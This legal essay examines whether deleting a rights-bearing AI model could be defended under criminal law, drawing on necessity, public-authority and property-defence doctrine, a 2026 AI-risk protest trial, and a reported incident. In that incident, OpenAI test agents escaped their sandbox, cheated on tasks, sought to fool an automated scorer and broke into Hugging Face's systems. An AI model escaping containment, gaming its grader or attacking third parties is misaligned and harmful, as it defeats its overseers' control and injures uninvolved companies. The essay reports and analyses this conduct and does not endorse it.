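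The Department also declined to say whether a killing that failed one of its three conditions could still be lawful. It said only that meeting all three was enough. Rules for deletion would need to state what a regulator may not do, or they would hardly limit him.

Still, the Department avoided the Israeli government's mistake of trying to derive a power from necessity. It relied on the president's constitutional duty to protect the country, the right of national self-defence, and a 2001 act in which Congress authorised military force against al-Qa'ida. The federal crime of killing an American abroad covers only "unlawful" killings, and the Department argued that this excludes killings by officials with public authority. The argument has the right form, but the authority from Congress was very general. Congress had not specified when the government could kill a citizen, so the executive wrote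 the conditions and decided for itself whether a case met them.

### Acting under public authority

The Department cited section 3.03 of the Model Penal Code, which justifies conduct that another law, or a court's judgment or order, requires or authorises. That other law may define a public officer's duties, govern the armed forces or the conduct of war, or impose some other public duty. The section creates no new powers. In its commentary on the state's version, *Execution of public duty* (1972), the Hawaii State Legislature explains that other statutes and court judgments determine what is allowed. For example, if a statute lets officers break down a door to carry out a court order, an officer who does so commits no offence.

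A regulator charged with a crime for deleting a protected model would therefore have to point to the statute or order that allowed it. If the law treated the model as a person, a vague duty to "protect the public" might not be enough, because under Section 3.03 the Code's other sections govern force used against a person for the purposes they cover, such as protecting others. The regulator would then have to meet the same conditions as any private defender. Section 3.03 also requires express legal authority for deadly force outside war, but deleting a model would not count as deadly force under the Code.

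The section is more lenient towards people who help officials. It covers someone who believes the law requires or authorises her to assist an officer in his duties, even if the officer has exceeded his authority. An engineer who erased a model because a regulator told her to might have a defence even if his order was invalid. The regulator could not rely on that rule, but if he had believed he was carrying out a court's order, he would have a defence even if the court's jurisdiction was flawed.

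### Shutdown procedures and deletion orders

Suppose the company's written emergency procedure requires the engineer on duty to erase the model and all its backups within ten minutes if monitoring software reports attempted sabotage. A government agency needs statutory authority to infringe rights, but a private company does not need such authority for everything it does. Still, if the law makes deletion a crime, the company cannot create an exception by writing a procedure. An engineer who followed the procedure would have to show that deletion was necessary at the time, and the software's alert alone would not prove this.

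The procedure could also count against the company. Prosecutors would ask why managers who had foreseen the danger planned for erasing the model but not for pausing it. Under section 3.02 of the Code, a defendant who negligently caused the emergency cannot plead choice of evils to a crime of negligence. Some states make the defence even harder to use when the act was planned. Hawaii's version, *Choice of evils*, requires an imminent harm, and New York's, which the encyclopedia entry *Justification* quotes, covers only "an emergency measure" against an injury that is about to occur.

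Companies should still give their engineers a procedure to follow. Requiring two people to read the logs, call the waterworks and record their reasons would prevent some mistakes and give a court better evidence of what they believed. But to make the deletion itself lawful in advance, the company would need a statute that permits such procedures, perhaps after a regulator has approved them.

A regulator's deletion order is normally even more deliberate. Officials would test the model, discuss the results and draft the order over weeks, so they could hardly call it an improvised reaction. They would need legal authority even if AI systems had no rights, because the order would destroy the company's property. If the model had a right to continued existence, the ACLU's objection would apply, and the statute should require someone other than the regulator to decide whether the model is dangerous.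 A court might strike down even a clear statute, as Germany's constitutional court did with the law on hijacked airliners.

### When the legislature has already decided

Two conditions in section 3.02 of the Code prevent people from using choice of evils to reopen a question that the legislature has settled. Under paragraph (1)(b), the defence is unavailable if the law already provides an exception or defence for the specific situation. Under paragraph (1)(c), it is unavailable if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* lists cases in which courts used the first condition to refuse the defence to people whose situation fell under the rules on self-defence or defence of others.

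The leading example of the second idea comes from federal law, which does not follow the Code. Californians voted in 1996 to let seriously ill patients use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. A non-profit cooperative in Oakland, with a doctor as medical director and nurses on staff, supplied such patients. Federal law still prohibited this, so the federal government sued in 1998 and obtained a court order against the cooperative. The cooperative openly kept distributing the drug and argued that its patients medically needed it because nothing else relieved their pain and other severe symptoms. The federal appeals court accepted that this could be a defence.

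In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a necessity defence cannot succeed where the legislature has made a "determination of values". Congress had put marijuana in the most restrictive class of drugs, defined as having no accepted medical use, and had made an exception only for government-approved research. The statute did not mention necessity, but Thomas treated the lack of a medical exception as deliberate.

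The Court left open whether federal judges may recognise necessity when a statute does not provide for it. Schwartz, in a University of Chicago Law Review comment, found that defendants regularly claimed the defence anyway and that lower courts had ruled inconsistently on the question. An engineer charged under a federal AI statute might therefore have no necessity defence even if she met every condition in the Code.

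Three justices agreed with the result but thought the Court should have ruled only on distribution, leaving open whether a patient who would otherwise starve or suffer terribly could plead necessity for using the drug herself. Their distinction is close to the Israeli one, since the cooperative was running a permanent service and such a patient would be responding to her own emergency. A court might likewise refuse the defence to a company that deleted protected models as a matter of policy, but still consider it for an engineer who did so once.

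A regulator's necessity defence would depend heavily on whether the legislature had considered deletion. Suppose a statute allowed officials to restrict or pause a dangerous model but required a judge's order to delete it. A regulator who deleted a model without that order would be in much the same position as the cooperative, because the legislature had already set a condition for deletion. If the statute did not mention deletion at all, the regulator could argue that the legislature had not considered it. This argument is stronger for a law written before any AI system had rights, because legislators would have had no reason to authorise deletion.

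### Powers over AI models in 2026

The European Union's AI Act is such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build many different products on. Under the Act's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article does not mention deletion. Elsewhere the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it off the market, and recalling it as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, so a provider could do everything the Commission may ask for under Article 93 and still keep the model's weights.

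Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than 9 billion euros. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents and get access to a model to test it. Christoph describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures, and doubts that the office has enough staff for its task.

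Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these fail. Article 93 permits a formal dialogue before a request but does not require one, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency. Even so, a request to withdraw a model from the market would not help the engineer who has only an hour to act, and it might not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

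National authorities in the EU may be able to go further against finished AI systems, as opposed to the general-purpose models they are built on. The AI Act extends to these systems the EU's general regulation on product safety checks, which lists destroying a product or making it inoperable among the measures authorities may require. That regulation was written with goods such as unsafe toys in mind, so a court might hesitate to read it as permission to destroy something with a right to exist.

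California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act as enacted gives no official the power to withdraw a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

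American officials have nevertheless had AI models deleted under older law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, reached a settlement requiring the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The Commission treated the models as something the company should not keep after misleading its customers, and did not claim that they would attack anyone. A company's deception would be a poor reason for destroying a model that had rights of its own.

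## The 2026 trial of Wynd Kaufmyn: AI risk pleaded as necessity

Officials can use powers like these, but a citizen who thinks officials are doing too little cannot. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher from Berkeley, California, helped block the entrance of the AI company OpenAI and planned to argue in court that the danger of AI had made this necessary. She deleted nothing, and nobody claimed that OpenAI's models had rights, but her trial matters to the engineer because she tried to justify breaking the criminal law by the danger of AI.

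### The blockade and the verdict

Kaufmyn helps lead Stop AI, a non-violent group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically everything. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

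Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She faced up to a year in jail. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn pointed to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". The defence subpoenaed Altman to give evidence, and *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that he received the subpoena on stage at a public event. The court quashed it in December 2025. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did testify to the jury for the defence.

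In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026), Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She must also stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but the press coverage mentions no appeal against the convictions.

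### Whether the jury considered necessity

Neither the press coverage nor the district attorney's statement shows whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. A California judge may refuse to instruct the jury on this defence if the defendant has not offered substantial evidence for every element of it. Kaufmyn was still saying "If we get the necessity defense" when the trial began.

IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument that the blockade was necessary, and ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), in Hebrew, reports that her fears did not persuade the jurors. Neither describes the judge's instructions. The verdict does not show whether the jury was told to consider necessity, because jurors would have convicted her if they had never heard of the defence, and might have convicted her if they had considered it and found it unproven.

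Russell's appearance does not settle it either. In the 2016 trial of five activists who opposed oil trains in Washington State, the judge heard three days of testimony from witnesses including a climate scientist and a doctor, then refused to instruct the jury on necessity, according to The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016).

Russell's evidence might also have helped to show that Kaufmyn honestly believed she could plead necessity. The California Court of Appeal considered a similar belief in *People v. Hsiung* (2026), published a few weeks before the verdict in her trial. Wayne Hsiung had helped to organise protests at two poultry farms where activists removed birds they thought were suffering. The judges held that he could not plead necessity, but that the jury should have heard evidence that he honestly believed he could. One of his charges, trespassing with intent to interfere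 with a business, requires proof of a particular purpose, and the judges thought that an honest mistake about the law could show that he lacked it. Kaufmyn faced the same charge, so her lawyer could have offered Russell's evidence on this point even if the judge had refused to recognise necessity as a defence.

This part of *Hsiung* may not last. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reported in July that both sides had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case. The attorney general's office complained that under the ruling "a belief in necessity is now a defense". If the ruling stands, an engineer charged with a crime of this type could rely on a lawyer's advice that she was allowed to delete a dangerous model. Legislators could prevent this by requiring prosecutors to prove only that she deleted the model knowingly, whatever her purpose.

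Even if Begert did give the instruction, the verdict would have little legal weight. Juries do not give reasons, their verdicts do not bind other courts, and this case was about a padlocked door, not the deletion of an AI system. The trial does show that a defendant can have an AI expert testify before a jury in a trespassing case. A federal judge was more restrictive that spring in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she limited what Russell could say about human extinction and told Musk's lawyer that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible. But Musk was suing over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so extinction risk mattered less to his case than it would to a plea of necessity.

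### California's elements of necessity

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM 3403, requires the defendant to prove the defence, though only by a preponderance of the evidence. The engineer would be worse off in California than under the Model Penal Code, which requires the prosecution to disprove the defence.

The defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else. Human extinction is a significant evil, but Kaufmyn would have had great difficulty showing an emergency. In *Hsiung*, the judges relied on a dictionary that defines an emergency as unforeseen, and found that months of preparation were inconsistent with one. A group that arrives with a chain and a padlock has also planned ahead. Kaufmyn gave her reasons from jail in a Democracy Now! interview, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary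 Threatening Humanity* (2026). She cited present harms, such as surveillance and lost jobs, and the prospect that AI systems will take control and may kill everyone. The present harms were not sudden, and nothing suggested that a takeover was about to begin.

Hsiung's supporters object that cruelty does not stop being an emergency because it continues. California judges once accepted a similar argument, holding that a homeless man who had broken a ban on sleeping in parks was entitled to the necessity instruction, even though he had presumably been homeless for some time. But he had to sleep somewhere that night, while Kaufmyn could have protested on another day with much the same effect.

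She also had to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. The police had offered her a place to protest legally a few feet away. To stop OpenAI, she could have campaigned for legislation or gone to court. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies to freeze the development of the most advanced AI (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). After her conviction, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to City Hall because legislators were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

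She might reply that an alternative is adequate only if it has a real chance of working in time, but judges have been strict about this. Hsiung had complained repeatedly to the authorities, who did nothing. He had not sworn a complaint before a magistrate, however, so the appeal judges doubted that he had run out of options. In *In re Weller* (1985), people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory lost because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. The court accepted that people may later regard some lawbreaking as necessary, but thought that nobody could decide this at the time with legal precision.

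The defendant's act must not have created a greater danger than the one she avoided. If extinction was a real prospect, Kaufmyn easily met this condition, but so would someone who burned the building down. Comparing harms hardly limits what a person may do when the stakes are this high, so courts have to find limits in the other elements of the necessity defence.

The defence required that Kaufmyn believed the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm, and that a reasonable person would have believed it too. Few people would doubt her sincerity. Russell's testimony could help with the second requirement by showing that sensible people fear advanced AI. But a jury could believe everything he said about AI and still doubt that chaining a door would help prevent the harm. Altman's evidence would have had the same weakness.

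Finally, the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Kaufmyn had no part in building OpenAI's models, so this was no obstacle for her, though it could be one for an engineer at the company that built the dangerous model.

California judges also ask whether allowing the necessity defence would contradict the state's public policy. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the court refused the defence to protesters who had committed crimes to prevent abortions, which the law protected. Developing AI was also lawful, but it was not a protected right, which weakens the comparison with Kaufmyn's case.

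### Indirect protest and direct effect

Federal judges have ruled out necessity for most protesters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters against American involvement in El Salvador had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood around and obstructed its work. The Ninth Circuit held that nobody can plead necessity for indirect civil disobedience, meaning breaking a law other than the one being protested. It gave three reasons. A court cannot treat a lawful policy of Congress as a harm to be weighed against a crime. The protest would not end the policy, because somebody else would still have to decide to change it. And people who want Congress to act always have the lawful alternative of petitioning it.

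Kaufmyn did not object to trespass law, so her protest was indirect in this sense. *Schoon* does not bind California's state courts, and its first reason fits her case poorly, because OpenAI is a private company and was not carrying out a policy of Congress. The other two reasons fit better, because the blockade could work only by persuading legislators, the public or OpenAI's managers to act, and she could have tried to persuade them lawfully.

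*State v. Ward* (2019) is the best precedent for a defendant like her. In 2016 Ken Ward broke into a pipeline site in Washington State and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge excluded his evidence of necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. The state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because excluding the evidence had violated his constitutional right to present a defence. Ward had offered evidence that he had spent decades trying to get action on climate change by lawful means, with little success, and the court thought a jury should decide whether he had a reasonable legal alternative. The court did not rule that he was justified, only that he could argue necessity to a jury.

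Washington's version of the defence is also easier to meet than California's. It does not list an emergency as a separate element, and it covers acts that minimise a harm as well as those that avoid it. Ward did stop some oil temporarily. A locked office door on a Saturday might have kept a few OpenAI employees from their desks, but the data centres where companies train their models can run without those employees.

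Three drivers used their cars to shield a march in Minneapolis from traffic. A judge acquitted them of petty misdemeanours, finding a "direct, causal connection" between their breaking the law and preventing the harm, according to Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court*. Like Kaufmyn, they were taking part in a planned protest, but it helped their case that the cars protected the marchers directly, without anyone having to be persuaded first.

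### The engineer and the saboteur

The engineer resembles these drivers more than she resembles Kaufmyn. Once she has deleted every copy, the model cannot send the commands, whatever the company or the legislature decides. She also has only an hour, too little time for a lawsuit or a campaign. Only practical alternatives, such as calling the waterworks or disconnecting the model, count against her.

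California's rule for escaped prisoners shows how a court might treat an engineer who deleted a dangerous AI system. In *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), the court allowed a prisoner who had fled an imminent sexual attack to plead necessity. She had to show, among other things, that she had no time to complain to the authorities or that earlier complaints had been futile, and that she reported to them as soon as she was safe. The engineer could make a similar case if her managers had repeatedly ignored her warnings and she reported the deletion at once.

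It would stretch *Hsiung* too far to use its emphasis on planning against the engineer if her company had rehearsed deletions. Prosecutors might argue that she had carried out a plan and not responded to an emergency. But Hsiung chose the day of his protest in advance, whereas an engineer who has practised for a dangerous model does not know when one will appear, and her practice makes the deletion no less urgent, just as a fire drill does not make a later fire any less of an emergency.

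The case of an activist who broke into a data centre and deleted a protected model would fall between Kaufmyn's and the engineer's. Like Ward at his valve, she would act on what she considered the source of the danger. But if the model was only answering customers' questions and she feared what it might do in a few years, there would be no emergency, and she would have plenty of time to approach a regulator or a court. If the company had a backup elsewhere, she would not have removed the danger. She would also have more to justify than Kaufmyn if she destroyed the only copy, because nobody could restore the model, whereas police can cut a chain off a door in minutes.

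## The attack on Hugging Face: what harm, which attackers, and whose defence

Kaufmyn acted because she feared what AI systems might do one day. A few weeks after a jury convicted her, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a running instance of a model that could operate a computer and work on a long task without supervision. The agents had no legal rights, so OpenAI needed no defence for switching them off. If they had held a right to continued existence, deleting them would have been hard to defend, because they injured nobody and many of them took no part in the attack.

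### Three days in July

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. On 8 July agents escaped that environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

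The company let two outside groups, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (an AI safety laboratory), study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

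Many of the agents had test tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. They had already got the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's systems. The scorer did not actually check how they had got their answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

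OpenAI emphasises a different motive, the search for solutions to the tasks. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, and found that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. Its staff did not have time to check these classifications closely. The agents did not set out to hurt anyone on either account. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the transcripts that METR read a few weeks after the article, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of them carried on. This contradicts the article's suggestion that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating.

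The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers, or processing units, that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. These figures come from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the break-in.

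Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about an attack on its internal systems. It stopped the tests that day, halted all use of the research model by 25 July, and moved the model's weights to restricted storage.

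### Force in defence of property

If the agents had been legal persons and an engineer had deleted them on 11 July to protect Hugging Face, she could not have claimed to be saving a life. She would have relied on section 3.06 of the Model Penal Code, which covers the defence of property. It allows force against a person if the force is immediately necessary to stop a trespass on land, or to stop someone from interfering with or carrying off "tangible, movable property". The defender must first ask the intruder to stop, unless she believes that asking would be useless or dangerous, or that serious damage would be done before she could ask. The engineer could probably have skipped the request, because most of the agents already knew that they should not be in Hugging Face's systems.

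The word "tangible" causes more trouble, because a server is tangible but the data on it is not. An intruder who copies a file leaves the owner with both the file and the machine. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff had not trespassed against its computers, because he had neither damaged them nor impaired how they worked. That was a civil case, but a criminal court might reason the same way. Section 3.06 would then cover the agents' takeover of machines but not their copying of code and data, which may have been the greater loss.

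The section permits deadly force in only two situations. The first is when an intruder is trying to put the defender out of her home without any claim to it. The second is when he is committing arson, burglary, robbery or another serious theft or destruction of property, and either he has used or threatened deadly force, or stopping him with milder force would expose the defender or someone with her to a substantial danger of serious injury. In the second situation, the killing is lawful because of the danger to people, whatever the property is worth.

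In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court reached a similar result for a man who had rigged a pistol to fire when anyone opened his garage door. The pistol shot a sixteen-year-old boy in the face. The court upheld the man's conviction for assault with a deadly weapon because a burglary of an empty garage threatened nobody's life. A company that set its servers to erase any intruding AI system automatically would face the same objection, since they would erase an intruder whether it endangered people or was looking for test answers.

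Read literally, though, section 3.06 would let the engineer delete a model to save a company's files if nothing milder would work, because the Code's definition of deadly force doesn't cover deletion. If a legislature added deletion to that definition, what the agents did at Hugging Face would not have justified deleting them. The choice-of-evils defence would hardly help the engineer, because a court would have to rank some stolen code and data above a person's existence.

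German law is more generous to owners. Section 32 of the Criminal Code covers attacks on property, and in 1920 Germany's highest court accepted a self-defence claim from a man who had shot and wounded a thief running away with fruit from his trees. Courts now refuse the defence when the harm is grossly out of proportion to the value of what is being protected, and shooting someone over stolen fruit has become the textbook example. Credentials for a company's production systems are worth far more than fruit, so the engineer would have a better chance in Germany than under an amended Model Penal Code.

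### When an attack on computers threatens life

In September 2020 criminals locked the servers of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and it stopped taking emergency patients. An ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors considered charging the attackers with negligent homicide, but they could not show that she would have lived if the hospital had admitted her. A defender would have had to prove only that she believed, or in many states reasonably believed, that patients were in danger and that she had to act at once, not that the attack caused a particular death.

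The clearest cases involve machines that can injure people directly. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave three examples of cyber operations that would count as a use of force under international law: causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated area, and crashing planes by interfering with air traffic control. The invented attack on the water plant belongs with these, but the break-in at Hugging Face does not. Although Hugging Face's models and datasets may end up in products that people's safety depends on, before anyone was hurt someone would still have had to tamper with a model, a hospital or manufacturer would have had to install it, and everyone would have had to miss the fault.

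An engineer watching such a break-in would not know where it would end. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold something useful for their test, and they might have searched a hospital's network for the same reason. An agent that shuts down a ventilator while looking for test answers is as dangerous to the patient as one that wants to kill him, so the agents' lack of malice would not have reassured her much. But their skill at breaking in shows only what they could do, and she would have needed some sign that they had reached systems like a hospital's, or soon would.

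### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been using the board for some hours, and METR found that over 90 per cent of them soon took part. At most about fifty of the non-joiners therefore came from this group. Most of the others had probably stopped running before the attack, or found the board only when the attack was nearly over. METR describes one agent that decided the activity was malicious and kept out of it. Another took part but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks".

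Criminal courts seldom treat membership of a group as enough for guilt. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to punish a member of the Communist Party only if he was active in it, knew that it aimed at violent revolution and intended to bring that about. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and help with it, encourage it or agree to help. These rules concern punishment, and a defender cannot wait for a trial. But self-defence under the Code also depends on what each person does, since it allows force only against someone who is using unlawful force or is about to.

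The laws of war are looser, since a soldier may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep. But guidance issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 treats a member of an irregular armed group as a fighter only if his continuing role is to take part in the fighting. People who merely recruit for, finance or supply the group generally remain civilians. If a court borrowed this distinction, the agents that carried out or directed the attack would be fighters. An agent that had only swapped ideas about cheating on the test would not, and neither would one that had helped build shared tools before anyone thought of using them against Hugging Face.

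The engineer could reply that she had no time to read 70,000 messages. If she deleted every agent that was active on the board on the afternoon of 11 July, she would have been right about the great majority. An agent's activity on the board is far better evidence than a defender usually has about a stranger in a crowd, and it would make her belief reasonable if she could not look more closely. But the agent that refused would still not be an attacker. Under section 3.09 of the Code, a person who is justified in using force against an attacker can still be guilty of recklessly or negligently injuring an innocent person. An AI statute would have to count deletion as an injury for the same rule to apply.

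Running on the same model as an attacker is much weaker evidence of taking part in the attack than being on the board. Only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents took part, a few per cent at most. The others might well have joined if they had found the board, but they had not attacked anybody. About 5 per cent of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and so did the AI agents that METR used to read the transcripts. METR relied on these agents although it could not rule out that they had misled it. Deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's weights because of the attack would have ended those attackers, METR's agents and every instance working for a paying customer.

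An agent's conduct also depends on its setup. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models try to break into other systems during this kind of test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model has the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its customers. These are OpenAI's early figures about its own products. If they are roughly right, a defender should pay more attention to how an agent is set up and what it is doing than to which weights it runs on.

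OpenAI nevertheless chose which models to shut down by their descent. It halted the research model, other versions from the same family, and models derived from it, whether or not they had attacked anyone. It had some reason to, because on 19 July agents running on another unreleased model had found material left from the earlier attack and used it to take control of an internal service again. This was sensible caution for models without rights. If each model had a right to continued existence, shared ancestry might justify searching it or stopping it temporarily, but would be a poor reason to delete one that had done nothing wrong.

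### The victim and the state

Hugging Face had done nothing to bring the attack about, so its own conduct could not have counted against its defence. But it had the least power over the attackers. It could and did shut them out, but their weights were on OpenAI's machines, and deleting the weights would have required breaking into another company's systems. The federal computer-crime law has no exception for victims who strike back. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019, neither of which passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, but not to destroy other people's data there.

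The attack also shows why legislators have been wary of such a right. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after it had shut them out. Some of the agents had been working through a computer belonging to another firm's customer, so a counter-attack might have hit another victim. Once the agents were out of its systems on 13 July, Hugging Face had no attack left to repel. Deleting them on 20 July would have been revenge or, at best, protection against a new attack, and Hugging Face would have needed separate evidence of that threat.

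The state could have acted for Hugging Face with a judge's permission. In 2021 the FBI got a court's approval to delete malicious software from hundreds of private computers in the United States without asking the owners. This is close to the power officials would need to delete a dangerous model. But malicious software has no rights, and the judge did not have to hear anyone on its behalf. If a court authorised the deletion of a rights-bearing AI system after hearing only the government, it would invite the complaint the ACLU made about targeted killing, that officials had assumed what they ought to prove. The FBI would also have had to trace the agents to OpenAI before it could tell a judge which machines it wanted to search.

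OpenAI, the agents' maker, could have acted fastest because it had the weights, the logs and control of the computers the agents ran on. Any engineer there who understood what was happening on 11 July could have stopped them. But OpenAI had also made the agents dangerous and put them where they could do harm.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that a maker in this position has a very weak claim to self-defence. They imagine a company, OpenMind, that in 2080 builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind hardly works. After the equivalent of millions of years of adjustment, she passes through states like dreaming or psychosis and then thinks coherently, with the abilities of a normal adult. By then the science of consciousness gives strong reason to believe that she is conscious.

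OpenMind tests whether Emma's goals are safe by putting her in simulations where she seems to have escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memories, alter her mind and test her again. They delete many copies of her in the process. Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company probably wrongs her, including deception, confinement and making her suffer. One of the ten is wrongful destruction, because they regard each deleted copy as a distinct person. They add in a note that death might be a much greater loss for Emma than for a human being, if she could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

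Bradley and Saad accept that killing a person can be permissible when it is the only available means of self-defence, but they give two reasons why OpenMind cannot claim this defence. Many copies of Emma died while too confused to threaten anyone, and even the coherent copies posed no immediate and significant danger. Deleting them resembles assassinating innocent scientists merely because they have abilities that could cause a catastrophe if misused. An objector may say that Emma is far more likely than any scientist to cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad reply that if so, her makers are to blame, and can "hardly" plead self-defence when they created her despite knowing the danger.

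The comparison with the scientists is convincing for the copies that had not done anything. It would also apply to most of the agents that OpenAI launched in July, which had the same abilities as the attackers but never touched Hugging Face. It does not apply to the 700 that broke in, because a scientist who is stealing from a laboratory is no longer innocent, although his theft would not justify killing him.

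The comparison with the scientists also weakens as the evidence about Emma improves. Nobody knows what a particular scientist would do with a chance to cause a catastrophe, but OpenMind tests Emma by giving her what she believes is such a chance. If a copy tries to exterminate people whenever it believes it has escaped, the company knows something about it that nobody knows about the scientists. OpenMind still has no immediate need to kill the copy, because it has the copy under control, but the case against killing Emma then rests more on her lack of opportunity than on her innocence.

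### The maker's fault

Their second argument, about fault, bears directly on OpenAI, although the company did not know in advance that its agents would attack Hugging Face. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test run whose agents were misusing an internal service, but they decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of that service. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking out of bounds, so the company had helped to teach them this behaviour.

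Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the choice-of-evils defence, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. Under the Code, someone is reckless if she consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she ought to have noticed it. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it restarted the tests so soon. Its lawyers would answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then found others, so the case for negligence looks stronger.

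If Emma's makers knew of the danger and had no good reason to take the risk, they were reckless by this standard and would lose the defence against a charge of recklessly destroying a rights-bearing AI system. If the statute punished only people who deleted such a system knowingly or on purpose, they would keep the defence under section 3.02(2). The Code's self-defence sections are more lenient still. They withhold deadly force from someone who provoked the attack in order to cause death or serious injury, but have no rule against someone who was merely careless. Bradley and Saad make a moral argument, not a claim about American law, but a legislature that agreed with them would have to write a stricter rule than the Code's, such as California's bar on defendants who substantially contributed to the emergency.

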